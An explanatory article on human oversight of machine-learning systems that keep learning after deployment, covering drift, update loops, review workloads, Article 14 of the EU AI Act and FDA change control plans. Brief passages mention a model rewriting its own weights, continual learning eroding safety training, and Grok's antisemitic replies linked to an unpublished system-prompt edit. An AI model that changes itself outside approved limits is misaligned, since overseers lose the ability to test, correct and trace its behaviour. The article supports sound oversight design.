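# Human oversight of machine-learning systems that keep learning after deployment

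## How a machine-learning system keeps changing after release

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many of these systems keep changing after release. For example, banks retrain their fraud detectors on recent payments, and chatbot makers rewrite their products' standing instructions. Human oversight aims to keep these changes within limits that people have chosen. It involves deciding in advance what may change, checking proposed changes, stopping or reversing bad ones, and keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. This differs from inspecting a finished product because a test covers only the version tested, and a different version may be in use a few weeks later.

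### Models, weights and versions

The system is built around a model, a mathematical function that takes an input (a patient's pulse and blood tests, a sentence, a card payment) and returns an output (a risk score, a reply, a fraud warning). The output depends on the model's weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation counts towards the result. A simple medical score may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions.

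Training is the procedure that sets them. The computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error on the example, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Training repeats the step over thousands or billions of examples. (Decision-tree models, common in banks and hospitals, store cut-off points in place of weights, but training fits those to past data too.)

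Deployment means putting the trained model to real use. The deployed system includes the model, the surrounding software, the prompts (plain-language instructions that a language model receives along with the user's words), stored memory, and the people who act on the output. An update is any change after release that can alter the system's outputs, whether the change is to weights, data processing, thresholds, prompts or memory.

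A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. Chatbots deliberately add randomness to their replies, so a chatbot counts as locked if the odds of each reply to a given input stay fixed. Epic, whose software holds patient records in many US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis warning as a locked model with static coefficients. The second version, released in November 2022, trains on local data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. An adaptive model keeps changing while it is in use, without a separate release, so local training alone does not make a model adaptive.

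### The ways a deployed system changes

Most retraining happens in batches, meaning that a team trains a new version on accumulated data and then releases it as a separate step. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the data-platform company Snowflake, describes a typical schedule in which the pipeline sits idle for a week, starts on Monday night, and some hours later produces a candidate, the version proposed to replace the incumbent (the version in use). *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) describes monthly retraining as one company's normal practice for forecasting computing capacity.

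In online learning, the system applies the training step above to each new observation, or to a few at a time, while it keeps serving users. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared online learning with models frozen between retrainings in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. When the model learned from every case as it came in, no policy for full retraining beat never retraining by a practically important margin in any of 54 comparisons. When the model was frozen between retrainings, the choice of policy shifted accuracy by 15 to 55 percentage points after the data changed. This evidence for online learning is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used a simple linear model and revealed the right answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a lender waits months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Online learning also leaves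 no natural pause in which a person can examine a candidate model before it reaches users.

Reinforcement learning from user behaviour trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. For example, a suggested line of code gets a positive reward if the programmer keeps it and a negative one if the programmer deletes it. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The maker of the coding assistant Cursor has run cycles of feedback and training that took about five hours each.

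The remaining routes do not change the organisation's own weights. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is generally looking up notes in a separate database. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's Claude does this. According to S&P Global (2026), what companies call learning in generative AI is mostly conditioning on the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The outputs still change, and agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) can accumulate a lot of this stored memory.

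Editing the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before every conversation, can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour. After the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, its maker, xAI, blamed wording in the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this wording did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published.

Finally, a supplier can replace the underlying model. Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet partway through the experiment in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, and the researchers, who knew about the upgrade, had to test both versions. In *VLM-Based Mesh Segmentation Framework for DDH Robotic Ultrasound*, which used an Alibaba model to grade scan quality, a similar change could have gone unnoticed because the archived records give the service's name but no fixed identifier for the model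 version. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for organisations that have adapted a supplier's model to their own field. They can stay on the old base model and accept its limits, or move to the new one and rebuild its specialist abilities.

### Why organisations update: drift

Some updates fix faults or add features, and others add facts from after the training data ended. The main reason to update predictive systems is drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how those inputs relate to the right answer.

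The joint distribution of the inputs $x$ and the outcome $y$ factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Drift comes in three kinds, depending on what changes.

- The inputs change, $P(x)$. At a hospital in Western Australia, the mix of complaints that brought people to the emergency department differed markedly from the 2016–2017 mix in nearly every quarter from 2018 to 2023, according to Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*.
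- The frequency of outcomes changes, $P(y)$. In the payments data of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the share of fraudulent transactions fell from 3.49% to 3.13% between two successive periods.
- The relation between the two changes, $P(y \mid x)$. Certain patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that a doctor would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 may now mean COVID-19, an example from *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment*.

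These shifts can occur together, since a shift in who arrives usually also shifts how often the outcome occurs. The terms for them are also used inconsistently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same broad phenomenon, whereas statisticians tend to reserve "concept drift" for the third kind.

Drift does not always make a model perform worse. Dasari examined a public fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted between the first half and the second, yet the model's performance did not consistently fall.

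The best-known measurement of how models decline with age is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paired four standard model types with 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, giving 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it a random number of days later, and compared the later error with the error at training time. Quality declined with age in 91% of the pairs, although the team had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for years even though the data visibly drifted. On one dataset, a neural network became very inaccurate after a good first year while a plain regression's accuracy stayed steady, so drift in the data could not be the whole explanation. The 91% figure does not measure how much quality declined, and it comes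 from small models predicting single numbers.

Newer studies differ widely on how well models perform over time. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier predicting engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Without retraining, the classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, and quarterly retraining restored much of the loss. The fraud models in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* lost 24–30% of their F1 score, a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, over four periods. Retraining reduced that decline but did not stop it. By contrast, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length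 of Stay* found that a Hong Kong mortality model trained on 2008 data still reached an AUROC of 0.85 in 2018.

Williams and colleagues' admission study shows how the choice of metric can hide a decline in performance. Their model, trained on 2016–2017 visits and not updated afterward, ranked patients slightly better in later years than in its training period (average AUROC 0.875 against 0.860). But the hospital wanted to add up the probabilities to forecast how many beds it would need, and the average daily error of that forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds. Retraining every three months gave no further benefit, with an error of 4.5 beds, a difference too small to count as real.

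### The update loop

An invented example will serve from here on. A hospital uses a score to predict which of its patients will deteriorate. Of every 100 patients who do deteriorate, the score catches 80 in time and misses 20. Once a month the hospital retrains it on its own records. Each retraining goes once round the update loop:

1. Collecting data. The record system logs each patient's readings, the score, and what happened afterwards.
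2. Filtering. Staff remove duplicates, test entries and patients whose outcome nobody recorded.
3. Making a training signal. Someone decides what counts as deterioration (an emergency transfer to intensive care, say), and every record gets a 1 or a 0. This is less clerical than it sounds. A patient whom nurses treated early because of an alert may never deteriorate, and then enters the data as a 0. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* lists vigorous early treatment among the causes of concept drift for this reason: fewer patients with the same readings go on to deteriorate.
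4. Changing the model. A training run produces the candidate. The incumbent goes on scoring patients in the meantime, however stale it has become.
5. Testing. The team compares candidate and incumbent on records that it kept out of training.
6. Releasing. If the candidate passes, it takes over. The hospital keeps the old version so that it can carry out a rollback, a return to an earlier version.
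7. Monitoring. Staff watch the inputs, the alerts and eventually the outcomes, and these become the data for the next round.

The delay before the last step varies greatly between fields. A hospital learns within days whether a patient deteriorated. In an example from Snowflake, a model predicts which customers will leave within 90 days, and a team may need months to confirm that its accuracy has dropped. Other kinds of update shorten the loop. Online learning combines steps 4 to 6 into one, and a prompt edit can begin at step 4 with no new data.

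### Why updating carries its own risk

Suppose next month's candidate also catches 80 of 100. It may catch five patients whom the incumbent missed and miss five whom the incumbent caught. Each of those five misses is a regression, a case the candidate handles worse than the incumbent, and it doesn't show up in the average. Fresher data do not guarantee a better model. In the Hong Kong study, training on 2013 records gave better predictions for 2018 than training on 2017 records. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared policies over nine yearly periods and found that regular retraining ranked cases best on average, though how well it ranked them varied noticeably from year to year.

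Neural networks are prone to a more drastic failure called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys ability on the old. Each training step lowers the error on the current example without protecting what the network learned from earlier ones, which is stored in the same weights. Jiang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new, but the organisation must have kept the old data and have the right to reuse them. Retraining from scratch on old and new data together largely avoids the problem, but this is extremely expensive for a large language model, as Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Need Sleep*. A model may also lose something nobody thought to test. Goemans, Altman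 and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that a continually learning model could lose its safety training by accident.

### Which systems update their weights in late 2026

Businesses routinely update the weights of their predictive models, mostly by retraining them in batches on a schedule. Makers of large general-purpose chatbots mostly keep the weights fixed between releases, though they sometimes release new versions every few weeks. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as largely static once deployed. Goemans and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that if a model learned from every conversation, hostile users could teach it to be racist. Safety testing has also developed around fixed weights. A column in Mint in October 2026 observed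 that an evaluation before release would describe a continually learning model only as it was on the day of the test.

The exceptions are narrower products and, possibly, one large chatbot. The narrower products include Cursor and those of companies that use Trajectory, a startup that retrains openly available models on feedback from use. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, from November 2026, lists Harvey, which serves lawyers, and Rogo, which serves financial analysts, among Trajectory's customers. The chatbot is Grok 4.20. Aigazine has described a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning from it and running comparison tests before each release, but its report is weak evidence of how the weights change.

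Researchers are moving towards shorter update cycles. Google's sleep framework alternates a "wake" phase, in which the model holds new information in fast-changing components, with an offline "sleep" phase, which transfers that information into newly activated weights and rehearses it using text the model generates. When researchers taught a model one unfamiliar language after another, it kept the earlier ones almost intact, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The method is still research, but if a company shipped it, a chatbot's weights would change on a cycle outsiders could not see.

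A model can also change by editing its own weights directly, without a training run. In November 2026, researchers at six US universities had a model with 27 billion weights do this, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

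## Direction, approval and intervention: what people decide and when

People steer the hospital's update loop through direction, approval and intervention. Direction means making decisions in advance that apply to all later cases, such as which records the model may train on. Approval means accepting or refusing a particular update. Intervention means acting on a learning process or release that is already under way, for example by halting a training run. A hospital can do one of these well and neglect another. For example, it might have a careful release committee that meets on Thursdays but no way for a ward doctor to intervene when the score is failing on a Saturday night.

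### Who decides, on what information, and how fast

For the monthly deterioration score, a sensible division of work might look like this:

| Act | Who performs it | What they have to go on | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Senior clinicians, managers and developers, sometimes a regulator | Past performance, likely harms and the hospital's priorities, but nothing about the particular updates to come | Weeks or months |
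| Approval | A named reviewer or a small committee | The candidate's test results beside the incumbent's, and a list of what changed | Hours or days |
| Intervention | Whoever is on duty, such as an engineer or a safety officer | An alarm, a complaint or a few odd cases, often with no known cause | Minutes or hours |

Approval can take longer than intervention because the current model keeps working during the review. Waiting a day does little harm unless that model has gone wrong. Intervention usually has to come before anyone knows the cause, so the person on duty needs authority to act on weak evidence, and granting that authority is part of direction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interventions that policy fixes beforehand from those that staff work out on the spot. The hospital needs both a written rule for pausing the score and someone competent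 to judge a failure that the rule's writers did not foresee.

Online learning does not pause for people to examine a candidate version, so it removes approval almost entirely and leaves only direction beforehand and intervention afterwards. Prompt edits can also bypass approval, because an edit takes a minute and the organisation may never have thought of it as an update.

### Cases near the line

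Most oversight decisions can be classified by whether they set a rule or settle a single case, and by whether people make them before the process starts or while it is running.

If a faulty feed records every pulse as zero for a day and an engineer removes that day from the training set, the removal is an intervention, because it settles one case in a loop already under way. The software would drop the day by itself if the hospital already had a rule to discard any day on which more than 5% of readings were impossible. The only human act would then be setting that rule months earlier, which is direction.

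Restoring an old version is the simplest intervention, but it is also an update because it changes the system's outputs. It still needs approval, since staff last tested the old version on an older mix of patients. In an emergency, that approval can reasonably come afterwards, as a review within a few days. If the hospital then decides to stay on the old version and stop retraining, it has set a new direction for the system.

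Lowering the level at which staff are alerted to drift in the inputs is direction, even if a scare the night before prompted it, because the change affects every later day. Lowering the risk threshold for alerting a nurse from 10% to 8% changes what the deployed system does, so it is an update and needs approval like any other. Lowering that threshold for one weekend during an outbreak is closer to an intervention.

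The hardest case is rewriting a reward rule after seeing bad behaviour, as Cursor's developers have done. Engineers who change the rule partway through a run in response to a live incident are intervening in that run and directing every run after it. Intervention and direction call for different people. An engineer on duty at 2 a.m. with a handful of bad examples is well placed to halt the run, but shouldn't decide alone what the system is rewarded for over the next six months. At the hospital, the engineer can halt the run that night, and the people responsible for direction can write the new rule later that week.

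Reversibility is a better guide to how many people should have to agree to a decision than to whether the decision is direction, approval or intervention. Most rules can be rewritten, while some interventions are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a record. Even a reversible act may come too late, since removing records after a model has trained on them does not change its weights. One person can safely have the power to pause training, because someone else can restart it, but permanent deletion should require a second person to agree.

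### Whether direction counts as oversight

Theories of human control differ in how much of this they cover. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea of supervisory control from the 1970s onwards for machines such as remotely operated submersibles. Sheridan gave the human supervisor five tasks: planning, teaching the machine its instructions, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The first two are direction. A scale of automation that Sheridan published with William Verplank in 1978 also covers approval. At one level the machine acts only if a person agrees, and at another it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The account fits a learning system well, except that in an update loop the machine learns from incoming data as well as from the supervisor, and the supervisor may not know what it has learned from the data.

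More recent definitions are often narrower. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system. The definition includes adjusting parameters to improve results but excludes "making engineering decisions". *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, describes oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs. One of the seminar's working groups treated training and design as enabling oversight, not as part of it. Under these definitions, writing the reward rule would probably not count as oversight, although it influences a learning system more than almost anything a person does later.

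Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of the same seminar, partly repair this by adding two layers to real-time oversight of single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers watch aggregate results over days or weeks and may recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report in real time, while a system designer watches for drift and eventually retrains the model. They therefore treat retraining as an intervention to fix a problem that monitoring has found. This only partly fits the hospital's score, because its retraining happens every month whether or not anyone has found a problem. Retraining can also cause the harm itself, in which case the intervention may be to stop it.

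Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw the boundary differently. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures, and oversight as review after the fact or work at the level of policy and governance. Direction includes both, since the hospital's policy on training data is oversight and the filter that enforces it is control. Approval is just as hard to classify. In their example, managers can describe a factory line with human inspectors either as an automated line under human oversight or as a single system that includes people. The person who approves each candidate could also be described in both ways.

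A learning system blurs the line further, because people review March's errors after the March model has been used but before the April model is. Manheim and Homewood accept that classification is partly a management choice. They ask organisations to record which risk each measure addresses, what people do, what the measure depends on and how it can fail. When a system is updated repeatedly, this record is more useful than the classification.

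They also argue that real-time human oversight of code changes written by language models is not meaningful, because even a system's own developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. Changed weights are even harder to read than changed code. A reviewer who approves a new version of a neural network is therefore judging its behavior on tests, so the approval is only as reliable as those tests.

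### What the person in charge needs

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight, all of which apply to someone who approves updates. Causal power means the person can change the outcome. They warn of "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button. A reviewer also lacks causal power if the release manager always overrules their refusals. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. This knowledge goes out of date when the system keeps learning. For example, a doctor who has learned over a year which patients the score tends to miss may be wrong about the version released this morning. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention, which is difficult when nearly every update is harmless. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, and a bonus for frequent releases works against that. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight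 of AI* (2025), which drew on design workshops, adds that more satisfying and motivating oversight jobs could make fitting intentions more likely.

Philosophers working on autonomous weapons reached a related view. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, since someone can press a button by reflex without the information or options to do anything better. They set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

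Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each action, so good direction can in principle keep a highly autonomous system under control. But when a system keeps learning, one part of tracking can improve while the other gets worse. Retraining may help the score follow the facts, such as a new mix of patients, while weakening its response to a reason the doctors care about, such as catching rare but deadly conditions. Tracing also becomes harder with every update. If the score misses a patient in December, the cause may be a labelling choice made in March and carried through nine retrainings. Without a record of who decided what, the hospital could name the person who signed the last release, but that person may have had nothing to do with the labelling choice.

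### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty of human oversight has similar gaps. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, requires providers (the companies that supply high-risk AI systems) to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state.

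These abilities mostly concern intervention and the handling of single outputs. The article does not mention approving a new version, and it involves direction only in that the provider must choose oversight measures before the system goes on the market. Langer and colleagues report that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made a similar point at the Dagstuhl seminar, saying that the Act's concept covers only some of the activities people call oversight. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, notes that other duties in the Act, including risk management, event logs and monitoring after sale, amount to oversight in a broader sense. Changes that a provider has declared in advance fall under separate rules.

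The requirement of a safe state is awkward to apply to a system that learns, because either the learning or the score can be stopped. Stopping the learning leaves the current model running, which is safe only if that model is sound, while stopping the score takes away a tool that nurses may have come to depend on. A provider who offers a single stop button should say which it stops.

In Principle also sets out three models from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines: a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision; a human on the loop, who monitors; and a human in command, who decides whether and how to use the system. For updates, these roughly match approval, intervention and direction respectively. The Act requires a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm each match. In Principle finds the Act poorly worded on whether deployers,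 the organisations that use a high-risk system, must exercise oversight, but concludes from the Act's purpose that they must.

None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

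### How much review people can do

A person can approve a monthly update with care. At the pace of Cursor's training cycles, about five hours each, the same policy becomes a staffing problem. A week has 168 hours, so it holds about 34 updates. If each review takes two hours:

$$\frac{168}{5}\times 2 \approx 67 \text{ hours of review a week}$$

This review would occupy 1.7 people working 40-hour weeks, but more are needed because candidates also arrive at night and on Sundays. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least five people. If training pauses during each review, the cycle lengthens from five hours to seven, and the load falls to 24 updates and 48 hours of review a week. If training continues during the review, the next candidate builds on weights that no one has yet accepted, so rejecting one update means discarding the next one too.

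The alternative is to set standing rules and have people review only the exceptions. Software releases any update that stays within the rules and sends the rest to a person. If one update in ten is an exception, the reviewer sees three or four a week and spends about seven hours reviewing them.

The case for having a person approve every update is that they may notice a fault nobody thought to write a rule about and stop it before it reaches users. Each release also has a named person behind it, which helps with tracing. The case for exceptions is that someone who reads 34 reports a week, nearly all of them harmless, will start to skim. Manheim and Homewood describe the result as a veneer of human oversight on what is really an automated process. Rules also apply the same way on Sunday night as on Monday morning, and a team can test them on past updates before relying on them.

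Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure that helps here: coverage × detection × remediation. For updates, coverage is the share of harmful updates that reach a reviewer, detection is the share of those that the reviewer recognises, and remediation is the share of recognised ones that the organisation then stops or repairs. Suppose a tired reviewer of everything recognises half the harmful updates, a fresh reviewer of exceptions recognises 80%, and the rules flag 70% of harmful updates as exceptions. If every recognised fault gets fixed, the two policies compare as follows:

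$$1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.50 \qquad\qquad 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.56$$

Reviewing exceptions comes out slightly ahead. But if the rules flag fewer than 62.5% of the harmful updates, requiring approval for every update is better, even with the tired reviewer. These figures are invented, and real ones will vary by system, but the example shows that the choice depends on how many harmful updates the rules miss.

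A team that reviews only exceptions cannot know this number, because it never looks at the updates that passed. It can address this by also reviewing a few of those, chosen at random. Two a week would add four hours, for a total of about eleven. Harmful updates are rare, so such a small sample would take months to give even a rough estimate, but it can expose a whole type of fault that the rules miss. Reviewing both the exceptions and a random sample is the most defensible policy for a five-hour loop. In the hospital's monthly loop, approving every update takes two hours a month, so there is little reason to do less.

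### Oversight as cover for a bad system

A more basic objection is that human oversight can make things worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well. Most of the evidence Green collected suggests they cannot. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override risk scores, but typically in ways that keep more people in jail before trial. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

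Green argues that such policies therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. For example, after Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

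The evidence applies only partly to updates. Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, so the studies concern judges and police officers deciding one case at a time. Someone approving an update has test results on thousands of cases and usually more time. Findings on single decisions are also less consistent than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. The argument about blame applies almost unchanged. If a company asks one person to approve 34 updates a week and a harmful one gets through, that person's name is on the release, although the managers who set the pace made the failure likely.

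Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The experiments start with lay people in a laboratory and move on to the professionals who will use the tool. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's case before the agency adopts the algorithm. Green models this approval on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that makes city departments get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, because greater accuracy and better supervision would not make them just.

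A council that approved the hospital's score in January would have approved only the version in use then, not later updates. Green does ask agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm after adoption, but for a learning system the written case would also have to explain why the system should keep learning at all, what it may learn from, and who can stop it. The demand for experiments is easier to apply. The hospital could slip candidates with known faults into the monthly review and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, the managers would have to improve the review or slow the updates, and could no longer cite the reviewer's signature as a safeguard.

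## Setting the limits of change in advance

A council that approves only the current version of the hospital's score would have to vote again after every retraining. It could instead approve a change envelope, which is a range of updates that an organisation has declared and assessed in advance and can make without new permission. The envelope is the main tool for directing the system because it lets the organisation decide, before anyone has seen the data that will change the system, what the system may become.

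An envelope is useful only if it specifies what may change, how far performance may move, which test decides, and what happens to a candidate that fails. "The model may improve over time" specifies none of this, so no candidate could fall outside it. With an envelope in place, the hospital's reviewer can still examine and approve each month's candidate, but the hospital doesn't have to go back to the regulator or its own board every time.

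### The US plan for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. This approach suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every quarter. Congress loosened the requirement in December 2022. FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without applying again.

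FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether software will install them without human review, and whether every customer gets the same version or each site gets its own. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving accuracy for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. FDA staff advised manufacturers in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) to keep the list short and the changes specific enough to test.

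The protocol covers data, retraining, performance testing and release. The manufacturer sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It also commits itself to recording any failure that it can't resolve and withholding the change. FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest one, and the comparison with the original matters more than it may seem. Suppose a score catches a share $s_0$ of deteriorating patients, and each update may lose up to $m$ percentage points. After $k$ updates, the two comparisons guarantee very different things:

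$$\text{latest version only: } s_k \ge s_0 - k\,m \qquad\qquad \text{original version: } s_k \ge s_0 - m$$

Suppose the original model scores 80% ($s_0$) and an update passes if it scores no more than 2 points ($m$) below the version it is compared with. If each update is compared with its predecessor, five updates could lower the score to 70%. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. If each update is compared with the original instead, the score stays at 78% or better, however many updates follow.

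In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. If the hospital's supplier planned both monthly retraining and support for a new pulse sensor, it would have to consider what the model would learn from a mixture of readings from the old and new sensors.

### What falls outside a plan

One of FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital score. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms and release the new version if its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Although this makes the model more useful, the manufacturer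 can't add the claim without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A skin-lesion program for family doctors may move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the specification in its change plan. A version for patients falls outside the plan and needs a new application, as does a version that uses a heat-sensing camera. In another example, a manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan but has to use a different method for deciding the right answers in the test data. That also requires a new application, so the plan's limits apply to the method as well as the result.

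Changes too minor to require an application don't belong in a plan, and the manufacturer just documents them. The manufacturer usually has to apply again to alter the plan itself. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the 2025 guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers sort these cases. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can go to court or have the product seized.

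### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network of a different type and three new inputs: age, sex and the amount of air the patient can forcibly breathe out. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

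IMVARIA's plan required version 2 to meet version 1's targets and to be "non-inferior" to it. This meant showing that its sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) were each less than 10 percentage points below version 1's. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from IMVARIA, reports the results of running both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so version 2 passed. The versions disagreed on ten patients. The percentages imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones, though differences this small could be due to chance.

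The 10-point margin for sensitivity was generous, because version 1 caught only 34 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and 10 points is about eight patients, nearly a quarter of those it caught. The company based the margin on the lower end of the uncertainty range for version 1's performance, which is wide when only 83 patients have the disease. Version 2 would have passed even with a 2-point margin, since the uncertainty range for its change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Reusing the same 300 patients for every later version would weaken the test, because developers gradually learn what passes, and FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. The case also shows that a plan can allow quite large design changes, such as a new type of network, and not just routine retraining.

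### How many devices have plans, and whether any learn in use

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 (5.4%) had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a list of modifications appeared for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four appeared for 72%.

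The study examined public reporting, so a plan that seems to lack an impact assessment may have one that only FDA has seen. Even then, a hospital choosing between products would not know what changes it was allowing the manufacturer to make. The researchers call the low uptake of plans a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Uptake may be low partly because plans are optional, and a company that expects to change its model once in three years may find an ordinary application easier.

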